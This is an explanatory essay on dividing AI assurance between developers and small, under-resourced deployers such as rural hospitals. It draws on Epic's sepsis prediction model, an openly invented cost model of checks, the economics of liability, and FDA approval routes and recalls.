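# Dividing AI assurance between developers and thinly resourced deployers

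## Who builds AI, who uses it and what can go wrong

AI assurance is the work of producing and judging evidence that an AI system does what it should, safely, in its intended use. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides this work into measuring how a system performs, evaluating its risks and communicating the findings. A company can do the work before it sells a product, and a regulator can require it as a condition of sale. The buyer can also do it, on its own premises and with its own data. Who does the work matters most for small buyers, because a 20-bed hospital can use the same software as a university medical centre but have nobody on staff who could test it.

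### A sepsis alert in a small hospital

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death among US hospital patients. Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, offers its customers a model that predicts sepsis. Suppose a rural hospital with 20 beds, which already keeps its records in Epic, switches the model on. The software gives each patient a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when a score passes a cut-off. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 731 hospitals were running the second version of the model in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 74% of hospitals that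 use predictive AI get at least some of it from the supplier of their patient-record software.

Epic tested the sepsis model at three sites and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who develops the condition than to one who does not; random guessing gives 0.5. Wong and colleagues then studied 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found values from 0.82 to 0.92. They tested how well the scores separated patients who would go on to meet the clinical criteria for sepsis from those who would not, but did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

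The study's patients came from Ann Arbor, Portland, Atlanta and Cleveland, mostly from large academic centres and a large safety-net hospital. No independent rural hospital took part. All four health systems had first fine-tuned the model on their own past patients, so the study gives no figure for the model without fine-tuning, which is how a 20-bed hospital would probably run it.

A regulator may also have examined the model, but the hospital cannot assume so. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions remains a device because clinicians are unlikely to have time for that review. A sepsis alert seems to fall into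 this category, and earlier guidance explicitly named sepsis prediction, according to TechTarget's *FDA Releases Guidance on AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Tools*. But the law can cover software that no regulator has examined. The trade publication MedTech Dive noted that a national study of hospitals' predictive models did not show how many of the models were medical devices.

### Developers, deployers and their checks

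Epic is the developer here, the organisation that builds the model or product and puts it on the market. (EU law says "provider" and device law "manufacturer".) The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the product in its own work. The roles can overlap. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), observes that a deployer who fine-tunes a model, as all four health systems in the sepsis study did, is also acting as a developer. Some products are built on another developer's general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which is used in products for many different purposes.

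An upstream check is made once by a developer, regulator or certifier, before or apart from any particular deployment. Epic's test at three sites is an example. A downstream check is made by or for a single deployer, on its own data, settings and ways of working. It may be a risk assessment, in which staff think through what could go wrong, or a local validation, which measures the product's performance on the deployer's data before or during use. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, recommend at least a silent run, in which the software calculates scores that nobody acts on and the hospital later compares them with patients' outcomes.

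### What a thinly resourced deployer lacks

Even a silent run is demanding for a small hospital. A thinly resourced deployer lacks the staff, data, money or bargaining power to test a product properly. Size is a rough guide to which hospitals fit this description. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, counts hospitals with up to 100 beds as small. It defines a critical access hospital as one with fewer than 25 beds, at least 35 miles from the next hospital.

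Someone has to extract the scores, decide what counts as a case of sepsis and do the statistics. Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) find in *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* that people who can do this tend to work in academic medical centres. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota School of Public Health likewise contrasts rural or critical access hospitals with well-funded ones, many of which can design models around their own patients and evaluate them in-house.

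A shortage of data is harder to fix than a shortage of staff, because a hospital cannot choose to have more patients. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for fitting the second version of the sepsis model to a site. A hospital with 5,000 such encounters a year would need seven years to collect them. Even measuring performance is difficult at that scale. If 2.2% of encounters involved sepsis, the lowest rate among the four systems in the sepsis study, a three-month silent run would include about 27 cases. If the model flagged 60% of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 40% and 80%. That many cases could reveal very poor performance but would be too few to choose a cut-off with any confidence.

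The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists cost, the lack of a financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires testing among the reasons for skipping evaluation. Money for buying tools is easier to find. In *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*, Zionts and Tahir (2026) expect a $50 billion federal programme to bring large numbers of AI health tools to rural America, despite little evidence that such tools improve care there.

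A deployer's bargaining power determines what it can demand from its supplier. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) describes a market with few alternatives to Epic and prohibitive switching costs. A small customer can hardly threaten to leave if the supplier declines to share its test results. The supplier's influence may also lead hospitals to adopt AI that they are poorly equipped to check. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found in a national survey that hospitals with weaker evaluation of their predictive models were more likely to be early adopters of generative AI.

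### Kinds of fault

A fault is a defect in a product, or in the way a site has set it up, that makes it perform worse than it should in its intended use. Where the fault comes from largely determines who could find it.

A common fault is present in every copy of the product. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards adds little to what they know. Wong and colleagues name this among the likely reasons for that version's poor results. A reviewer with the list of predictors could have spotted the problem without visiting a hospital. Common faults still harm some sites more than others. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a triage system that was right for 78.5% of adults and 67.1% of children. That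 gap would matter far more in a children's hospital than in one that rarely treats children.

A local fault arises from one site's patients, data, settings, connections to other systems or habits of use. During a patient's first hour, the second version of the sepsis model gives no reliable score until the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is available. At the University of Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a result, compared with 9.8% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Every copy of the model has this limitation, but the number of patients affected depends partly on how fast the hospital draws blood and runs the test. Epic warned its customers about the limitation, but only a hospital's own records show how many of its patients are affected.

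Sometimes a product's design or default settings cause the same local fault at many sites. Cut-offs may be one example. To flag 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues needed a cut-off of 14 at Michigan, 29 in Portland, 35 in Cleveland and 37 at Emory. If a supplier shipped the model with a default of 37 and every hospital kept it, Emory would get the performance it expected, but the other three would each miss more patients than they had planned for. Each hospital could discover this separately, at its own expense, or the developer could prevent it at every site by requiring a locally chosen cut-off before the software sends any alerts.

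Other faults appear only later, when the product or its surroundings change. Studies of the first version of the sepsis model used cut-offs of 5, 6 and 8. A hospital that kept a cut-off of 6 for the second version would get many more alerts than one using any of the four cut-offs above. Changes on the hospital's side can be harder to notice. New kinds of patients arrive or the laboratory alters its routine, and a model that passed its test two years ago no longer fits the hospital's conditions. The alerts can also change the timing of doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics, which researchers use to help identify sepsis.

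### Two ways to divide the work

One model of assurance places most of the checking with the developer. In the pure form of this model, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The product then goes through a conformity assessment, in which the developer, sometimes with an outside body, shows that it meets legal requirements before sale. A deployer such as a hospital looks for the certificate and follows the instructions. This appeals to thinly resourced deployers because one competent examination serves every buyer, including those that could never carry out their own. Developers also know things about their products that nobody else does, as commenters told the NTIA when it asked who should be accountable.

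The opposite model requires no check before sale. Each deployer assesses the risks of its own use and writes what it needs from the developer into a contract, such as test results, notice of updates, or compensation if the product fails. The argument for it is that consequences depend on context. Gulamali and colleagues point to a sepsis tool that reduced deaths in one setting and made no difference in another, although both had adapted their workflows to it. A certificate for the software would have been the same in both settings.

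Epic's first sepsis model illustrates how much a developer's results can differ from performance in the hospitals that use a model. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Patel and colleagues found values from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single network. A stricter examiner before sale might have required more test sites and found that the model generally performed below Epic's figures, but could not have told each of the nine hospitals where in the 0.54 to 0.72 range its own result would fall.

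The downstream model is weak because it depends on a capable deployer. Gulamali and colleagues argue that if the law simply required local validation, hospitals with few resources would be unable to comply and would have to go without AI. They want public money to fund technical help before the requirement is imposed. Perhaps a hospital that can't tell whether a sepsis alert works should go without it, but this argument is less persuasive when the alternative is relying on a tired nurse.

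Real systems combine controls on developers with checks by deployers. In US healthcare, regulators keep some products off the market, and hospitals are partly responsible for showing that the rest are safe and effective. The NTIA favours sharing responsibility along the whole chain, with developers telling deployers about intended uses and deployers reporting back on actual effects.

### Why failures are hard to count

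It is hard to tell which kind of check catches more failures, because the obvious counts, of harms and of faults, measure different things. Suppose the rural hospital's model gives no alert for a patient who then dies of sepsis. The death is a harm, but it does not necessarily mean the model is faulty, because a model with a cut-off chosen to flag 60% of cases will miss the other 40% even when it works as intended. A fault can also stay in the software for years without harming anyone, because nurses spot the patients themselves.

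If a hospital has no validation report, its assurance has a gap, but the model may still work well, and a model with complete documentation can be faulty. An inspector who counts missing reports therefore learns whether people did the checks, or at least the paperwork, but little about the software. In ONC's 2024 survey, 15% of hospitals using predictive AI did not know whether anyone had evaluated its accuracy.

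Recall counts are hard to interpret. In a recall, a developer or regulator acts to correct or withdraw a product already on the market. Each recall means that checks before sale missed a fault and someone later found it, so a rising number may reflect worse products or closer monitoring. The counts can also miss faults that a supplier deals with by issuing a new version. Epic released its improved sepsis model in 2022, and three years later more than 100 organisations had not moved to it.

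Some failures are missing from the evaluation data. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly by looking for patients who had received cultures and antibiotics, which is standard practice in such research. If both the model and the doctors missed a patient's sepsis, and the patient was never treated, their data do not show a missed case. The method used to evaluate a model's scores can matter as much as the choice of patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed the second version of Epic's model over 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately.

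Published studies cannot fill the gap, because testing a model and publishing the results both take resources. Patel and colleagues found 22 outside validations of Epic's models, most of them from university hospitals, and warn that unfavourable results may be less likely to be published. If a model performs badly at a small hospital where nobody has measured its performance, the failure goes uncounted.

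## How to compare an upstream check with a downstream one

Since past failures are so hard to count, a comparison has to start from the faults in a product and ask how many of them each kind of check would find. The answer depends on two quantities. The detection rate is the share of existing faults that a check finds when somebody carries it out. Coverage is the share of deployments in which somebody does. An excellent test that one hospital in ten performs will find fewer faults than a mediocre test that all of them perform. The basic relation is:

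share of faults caught = coverage × detection rate

Common and local faults need separate calculations, because a check can be good at finding one kind and poor at finding the other. A correction made before sale reaches every copy, so an upstream check has full coverage. A downstream check's coverage depends on what each site decides to do.

The upstream check is paid for once, however many sites use the product, but each site has to pay for its own downstream check.

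### An invented example

Suppose 200 hospitals use the same product (all figures here are invented). The product has 10 common faults, and each hospital also has 2 local faults. Counting a fault once for every hospital that has it gives 2,000 common faults and 400 local ones, or 2,400 in all.

The upstream check costs £2m and finds 60% of the common faults. It also finds 10% of the local ones, because a good examiner can foresee some of the problems sites will have. Finding six of the ten common faults at all 200 hospitals makes 1,200 catches, and the local faults add 40. The total of 1,240 is 52% of all faults, at about £1,600 per catch.

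The downstream check costs £50,000 a site. It finds 30% of the common faults, fewer than the upstream check does, because a hospital has less data and cannot inspect the product's design. It finds 60% of the local faults. If every hospital does the check, the total is 840 catches (35%). If only a quarter of them do, it is 210 (9%). Either way each catch costs about £11,900, since costs and catches fall together. (The quarter is invented too, but surveys in England and the US have measured real coverage.)

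The upstream check can also be combined with downstream checks at a quarter of the hospitals. This example assumes that the two are independent, meaning that a hospital is as likely to find a fault the examiner missed as any other fault. The upstream check leaves four common faults in every copy and 360 local faults across the 200 sites. The 50 hospitals that test then catch 60 more instances of common faults and 54 more local faults, which brings the total caught by both checks to about 1,354.

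| Who checks | Common faults caught (of 2,000) | Local faults caught (of 400) | Share of all faults | Total cost | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream only | 1,200 | 40 | 52% | £2m | £1,600 |
| Downstream, all 200 sites | 600 | 240 | 35% | £10m | £11,900 |
| Downstream, 50 sites | 150 | 60 | 9% | £2.5m | £11,900 |
| Upstream, and downstream at 50 sites | 1,260 | 94 | 56% | £4.5m | £3,300 |

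Adding the 50 downstream checks more than doubles the number of local faults caught, from 40 to 94. It raises the total share of faults caught only from 52% to 56%, at about £21,900 per extra catch, so someone looking only at the totals might well drop these checks. If finding local faults were the only aim, the downstream checks would be cheaper than the upstream one, at about £41,700 per catch compared with £50,000.

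The upstream check's price advantage also depends on how many customers the product has. The advantage is large with 200 customers, but at about 27 the two kinds of check would cost the same per catch, and with fewer the downstream check would be cheaper.

### What reporting adds

So far each hospital has kept its findings to itself. If a hospital that finds a common fault tells the developer, and the developer corrects every copy, one finding protects all 200 sites. Suppose 50 hospitals check and each has a 30% chance of finding a particular common fault. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.7^50, or less than one in 50 million, so if every finding reaches the developer, the developer will almost certainly learn of the fault.

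If hospitals report only 5% of what they find, each has a 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 chance of finding and reporting the fault. The chance that the developer hears about it from at least one hospital is 1 − 0.985^50, or about 53%. If hospitals reported 20%, that chance would be 95%.

With the upstream check in place and 50 hospitals testing, reporting just 5% of findings raises the expected number of catches from 1,354 to about 1,745, or 73% of the total. If all 200 hospitals tested but reported nothing, the expected number would be lower, at 1,696, and the checks would cost £12m instead of £4.5m. Reporting does little for a fault that exists at only one site, but it can help with a local fault repeated at several sites, because the developer may be able to change the default setting that causes it.

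### Which assumptions matter

The example assumes that checks are independent, but they may not be. Hospitals might find only the obvious common faults, which the examiner has already found. In the worst case, this overlap would cut the combined total from 1,354 to 1,290. If hospitals instead tended to find what the examiner had missed, the total could reach 1,450, but the ranking would stay the same in either case.

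Independence between hospitals matters much more, because the argument for reporting depends on it. Suppose all 50 hospitals run the same test script, written by the supplier, so that they all find a fault or all miss it. The chance that anyone finds it drops from near certainty to 30%. If each hospital that finds the fault has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that the developer hears of it drops from 53% to 28%.

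The comparison also depends on the share of faults that are local, which is 17% in the example. If every hospital did its own check, downstream checking would catch more faults than upstream checking once local faults made up more than 37.5% of the total. If only a quarter of hospitals checked, that share would have to exceed 91%. Low coverage therefore limits downstream checks much more than an unfavourable mix of faults does.

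Severity has a similar effect. The example counts every fault equally, but a badly chosen cut-off could do more harm than a minor bug in every copy. If a local fault did three times as much harm as a common one, downstream checks at all 200 hospitals would prevent as much harm as the upstream check. At quarter coverage, a local fault would have to do more than 50 times as much harm.

Delay also reduces the harm that a downstream check can prevent. If hospitals use a product for four years and test it after the first, each catch prevents at most three-quarters of the harm, so 840 catches prevent no more harm than 630 made before first use. A silent run avoids this loss. An upstream check is early enough to protect the first patient, but it delays the product for everyone, including patients the product would have helped. It is also too early to find faults caused by later changes at a hospital.

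### The cheapest cost avoider

In practice, unlike in the example, somebody has to be willing to pay for the checks, and the law affects who is willing by deciding who bears the loss after an accident. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that when it is uncertain whether something is worth its cost to society, the cost should fall on the party best placed to weigh its benefits against that cost. For accidents, that suggests the party that can avoid them most cheaply, often called the cheapest cost avoider.

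Under this test, the developer is plainly responsible for common faults. In the example, the developer would spend £2m to remove six common faults from every hospital, while the hospitals together would spend £10m to remove an average of three each. The hospital is usually responsible for local faults, because it has the records and knows how its staff use the alerts.

Making a thinly resourced deployer bear the loss from a fault will not produce a check if nobody there can do the work. In theory, a 20-bed hospital may be able to avoid its own local faults most cheaply, since a few days' work on its records could reveal what no outsider would see, but it may have nobody to do that work. The comparison should therefore include only parties able to act, and the developer, working with the hospital's data, could be the one that avoids the fault most cheaply.

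When nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever can induce the right party to act with the lowest transaction costs. They define transaction costs broadly, to include imperfect knowledge and any obstacle to negotiating. A developer already has a contract with each of its 200 customers and could require every one of them to choose a local cut-off. A small hospital that wants a change in the product has to persuade a supplier that can easily ignore it. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports that industry, government and academic participants in Singapore described "take it or leave it" contracts where deployers have few developers to choose from. The participants also observed that regulation often falls directly on deployers, even when they are not the most appropriate party to meet the obligation. The fallback test therefore seems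 to favour putting the cost on the developer first.

Calabresi and Melamed consider grounds other than efficiency, including the distribution of wealth. A legislature could spare rural hospitals a cost on that ground even if they could avoid the harm more cheaply than anyone else.

### When both sides can take care

Looking for a single cheapest avoider suits accidents that one party could prevent alone, but with AI products, the developer and the hospital can usually both reduce the risk. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) analyses accidents of this kind. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less than due care.

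Shavell finds that, between strangers, no liability rule based on care and harm leads both sides to choose the right amounts of care and activity. Under negligence, drivers drive carefully but too much, because a careful driver does not pay for the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability with a defence that stops careless victims from recovering their losses, drivers travel the right distance, but pedestrians walk too much. Each side would choose the right amount of activity only if it bore the whole loss, and they cannot both bear it.

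When the injured party is the seller's customer, how much care sellers take without liability depends on what customers know about the risk. Shavell's example is food poisoning in restaurants. If diners know the risk at each restaurant, they avoid the dirty ones, and restaurants take proper care even without liability. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for it, so restaurants take too little care without liability.

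A small hospital choosing a sepsis model is much like a diner who knows only the average risk across restaurants. It cannot tell a carefully tested product from a carelessly tested one, so it has no reason to pay more for the first. Developers may therefore take less care when deployers are weak, as may the deployers themselves. In the restaurant case, strict liability would restore the seller's incentive to take care. But customers use durable goods repeatedly, and Shavell notes that a customer sure of compensation has no reason to limit that use.

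### Deployers that cannot pay

Shavell's 1980 analysis assumes that whoever is liable can pay. Shavell (1986) drops that assumption in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, since $30,000 is all they can lose. Under strict liability, parties with very few assets take no care, and care rises with wealth. The problem is milder under negligence, because taking due care frees a party from liability. That makes care worthwhile even for some parties whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause.

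Suppose the £50,000 downstream check would reduce the chance of a £10m claim by one percentage point. It would prevent £100,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But under strict liability, a hospital that could pay at most £3m would save only £30,000, so it would have a financial reason to skip the check.

A thinly resourced deployer may have a second problem that this model leaves out. Shavell keeps the mathematics simple by treating care as effort that does not reduce the party's wealth. A poor party in the model can therefore always take care and lacks only the incentive. A real hospital may want to test its sepsis alert but have neither £50,000 nor a statistician. Greater liability cannot help that hospital, and might leave it with even less money for testing.

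Compulsory insurance has a similar limit. Shavell shows that it leads to proper care if insurers can see how careful each customer is and set premiums accordingly. If they cannot, a fully insured party has no reason to take care. An insurer could probably verify that a hospital had done a local validation, but judging its quality would be harder. Requiring a minimum level of assets would shut out some parties that could cover the expected harm. Extending liability to a wealthier party with some control over the risk is more promising here, since the developer is often such a party.

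Hay and Spier's *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005) analyses almost exactly this arrangement. In their model, a customer uses a product and injures a third party, much as a hospital using a faulty alert might harm a patient. If customers can pay for all the harm, the best rule makes them alone liable, because they will then demand safe products. If they cannot, Hay and Spier find that customers should pay what they can and the manufacturer should pay the rest. Under this rule, customers still take too little care, but the manufacturer has the right incentive to design a safer product.

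The rule can backfire when customers differ. Liability raises the product's price, and if the most harmful users are the least sensitive to price, the safer ones leave the market first. A rural hospital with no other way to detect sepsis early might keep buying at almost any price, even if it had set up the alerts badly. Hay and Spier also assume a perfectly competitive market in which buyers can see how safe a product is. But patient-record software has few suppliers, and hospitals can't judge a product's safety if they can't test it. Their result still supports making developers liable for harm that poor deployers cannot pay for, but it is a weak basis for predicting how prices would change.

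Safety rules that apply before any harm occurs do not depend on the injurer's ability to pay damages. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four considerations in choosing between rules and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and how much administration costs. A poor deployer's inability to pay counts in favour of rules, but the regulator's ignorance of local conditions counts against them. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

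### Free riding

Even parties that can afford to take care may leave it to others. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes three ways people's efforts can combine. Reliability may depend on the sum of their efforts, as when many people build a city wall together. It may depend on the smallest effort, if attackers go for the lowest part of the wall, or on the largest, if there are several walls and only the highest matters. Varian adds that holding responsible whoever can avoid harm at the lowest cost is correct only in special cases, such as when reliability depends on the sum of efforts.

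Finding a common fault is like the case where protection depends on the highest wall, because one thorough test is enough for everybody if the finder shares the result. Varian shows that in this case the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others free ride. That party also does too little, since it considers only its own benefit. If all 200 sites have the same fault, a hospital that spends £50,000 finding it gets one two-hundredth of the benefit.

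Local set-up is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a patient gets a useful alert only if the product is sound and the hospital has configured it properly. In such problems, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how reliable the system is, and nobody benefits from doing more than that party does. A thinly resourced hospital has high costs, so it is likely to be that party. Varian finds that strict liability is generally not enough here and that the law needs a standard of due care. Such a standard would achieve little with a hospital that can neither meet it nor pay damages.

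Because developers act first, one that expects its customers to test thoroughly may leave some of the work to them. In Varian's model, this happens when both sides have similar stakes and costs. If the first party cares far more than the second, it may do all the work itself. A developer that cares about its product's reliability therefore has little to gain from waiting for a 20-bed hospital to do the remaining tests.

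A legal duty on the deployer can tempt the developer to invest less in safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist company that adapts its technology. In one example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50 with no regulation. A legal minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone lowers it to 0.49, because the developer can invest less and rely on the specialist to comply. Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist raise safety to 1 and leave both companies better off, since each can now count on the other.

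*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider and several competing firms, and does not find the backfiring effect. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the simpler cost function that Laufer and colleagues used. In Tsoy's model, the firms spend less on safety when the provider spends more, but the total never falls as a result. The provider may still spend too little, because the fees it negotiates do not fully reward it for the benefit to its customers. When safety work becomes more expensive for the firms, the provider may do more of it, but never enough to raise the overall level. All the firms in the model are alike, so it cannot show what happens to one poor deployer among rich ones. Neither paper tests its predictions against data from real companies.

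### One check that fails everywhere

Most of these arguments favour putting much of the checking upstream. The main objection is that when a central check fails, it fails everywhere. In the invented example, the examiner has a 40% chance of missing any given common fault, and a missed fault reaches all 200 hospitals. If the hospitals did all the checking themselves, about 60 would find the fault and the other 140 or so would keep it.

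On average the central check still does better, leaving the fault at 80 hospitals compared with 140. But when it fails, it fails at every hospital at once, which can make the failure harder to notice. If only some hospitals have corrected a fault, their results will differ and someone may ask why, whereas a fault that every hospital shares can look like the product's normal performance. The examiner's method may itself cause the failure. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same scores from Epic's sepsis model can look good or poor depending on how the evaluator counts them. An examiner who used only the more flattering method would mislead every hospital.

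A central check could also discourage the local checks that might have caught its mistakes. In Tsoy's model, if there are enough firms, the provider can invest so much in safety that the firms invest nothing. This is a sensible saving if the provider's work is sound, but otherwise it leaves no second check to catch the mistakes. Cheng (2005) argues in *Redundancy and Reliability* that adding redundancy can even make a system less reliable, because the people in it free ride on one another.

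In the example, suppose all 200 hospitals had been testing the product and stopped when the upstream check began. Total catches would still rise from 840 to 1,240, but local catches would fall from 240 to 40. The objection is therefore a strong reason for capable hospitals to keep testing certified products. It applies much less to a 20-bed hospital that was never going to test, because it has no local check to lose. But that hospital still depends on the capable ones to tell the developer about the four common faults that the examiner missed.

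## Approval of medical AI before sale

A small hospital that will never test its own software depends on whoever tested it before sale. For medical devices in the US, that means the developer and the FDA. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 products on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026. About three-quarters of listed devices are for radiology, so most of what researchers know about device approval comes from software that works on scans, and much less comes from software like the sepsis alert.

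### Intended use and risk class

Approval starts with the intended use, which is the developer's statement of what the product does, who should use it and for which patients. Suppose a company has written software to detect bleeding in head CT scans. It could sell the software as a tool for moving urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list, or as a tool for diagnosing bleeding. The code might be identical, but a wrong answer would do more damage in the second case. The developer chooses which claim to make, and the FDA judges the product against that claim. If a hospital buys the list-sorting version and its doctors treat the flags as diagnoses, they are using it in a way the FDA never assessed.

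A device's intended use largely determines whether it is Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) or Class III (high risk). The FDA asks for stronger evidence as the risk rises, according to its *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. The lowest-risk devices generally need no review before sale.

### Three routes to market

Most devices of low or moderate risk take the 510(k) route, named after a section of US device law. The developer picks a predicate, meaning a similar device already legally on sale, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* requires both devices to have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the developer's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The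 FDA usually decides within 90 days.

The average 510(k) file has more than 1,000 pages, but it need not include a clinical study. For the CT software, the main evidence would probably be a test on stored scans that radiologists had labelled. If the scans included enough small bleeds, the test could reveal a common fault such as missing them.

Because the standard is relative, a weakly tested predicate sets a low bar for the devices that follow it. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may even cite a predicate that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled. The FDA can rule out a predicate on safety grounds, and has done so for 1,758 devices since 1976, most of them since 2012.

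When a device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, the developer can submit a De Novo request. The developer must show that the FDA's general rules, usually with extra requirements for that type of product, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the request succeeds, later developers can cite the device as their predicate. The first company to sell a new kind of scan-reading software may therefore face a harder review than later companies selling similar software.

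High-risk devices, such as those that sustain life, need full premarket approval. The developer must show safety and effectiveness without relying on a comparison, and this normally requires clinical trials.

Few AI products had gone through either of the more demanding routes as of July 2025, according to the counts in the FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

| Route | When it applies | What the developer must show | AI devices |
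|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Low or moderate risk, with a similar device on sale | The device is as safe and effective as the similar one | 1,195 |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | Rules for the new device type give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 36 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective in its own right | 16 |

The pattern has continued. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 authorisations between April and June 2026, of which 84 were 510(k) clearances.

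### How much clinical evidence there is

Windecker and colleagues collected the public information on all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. For 505 of them (56%), the developer reported a study of clinical performance. For 218, the documents stated that no such study had been done, and for the other 180, they did not mention whether one had been done.

Even when a summary reports a study, the evidence may be limited. Of the 505 reported studies, 193 were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the device on existing records. Only 41 were prospective without randomisation, and 12 were randomised trials. The remaining summaries did not state the design. Separate information on men and women was available for 29% of the studies, and on age groups for 23%. A children's hospital would often find nothing in the summary about how well a product works for its patients.

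Public summaries are much shorter than the files behind them. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the FDA's July 2025 update to its list left out most of the information in the applications. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the agency says its review evaluates "appropriate study diversity", so its reviewers may have seen results by age and sex that buyers cannot see. The review may therefore be better than the summaries suggest, but a hospital can't use unpublished results to decide whether a product suits its patients.

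### What the regulator does not see

In a 510(k) review, the FDA relies on what the developer submits. It does not typically inspect the developer's premises before clearing a device, but it may do so at any time afterwards. For some devices, developers can send their submission to a private reviewer recognised by the FDA instead of the FDA itself. Windecker and colleagues found that 437 of the 903 devices they studied were eligible for private review.

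The reviewer also works before most deployments exist. No file for the CT software could show how a particular hospital will set up its scanner, or whether the night staff will look at the reordered list. A good reviewer can foresee some local faults and ask for a warning in the instructions, but can't check whether anyone follows it.

Updates may also go unreviewed. A developer needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but the developer makes that judgement. The FDA recommends keeping a record of the reasoning. If the developer decides that retraining a model is not a significant change, the agency may not see that record until it inspects the company.

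Developers of AI products can also agree some changes with the FDA in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results would be acceptable. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The first such plans appeared in 2020, years before Congress authorised them. IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA issued its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and that 10.2% of new AI clearances included a plan by 2025.

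These plans let a developer quickly correct a fault shared by every copy of a model. But the FDA approves the test without seeing the updated model's results, so the check depends on the quality of the developer's testing. A plan could in principle also cover tuning a model to an individual hospital, which might make it easier for a supplier to correct local faults if the hospital could provide enough data.

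### Certification in Europe

In the EU, organisations called notified bodies, many of them private companies, do much of the work that the FDA does in the US. National authorities appoint and supervise them, and developers choose one and pay its fees. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a notified body audits the developer's procedures and examines technical documents, though for medium-risk products it may read only a sample. The developer must provide a clinical evaluation, which can draw on data from an equivalent device. Developers certify most products in the lowest class themselves, but the regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a higher class. Notified bodies know no more about individual hospitals than the FDA does. It is difficult to tell whether they find the more common faults because, as Windecker and colleagues note, Europe has no dedicated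 public list of AI devices with its CE safety mark. Without one, researchers cannot easily work out what proportion of these devices later had problems.

### Recalls of authorised devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices from the US list of authorised devices to the FDA's recall database. They found 182 recall events involving 60 (6.3%) of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these recalls, and delays or loss of function caused another 44.

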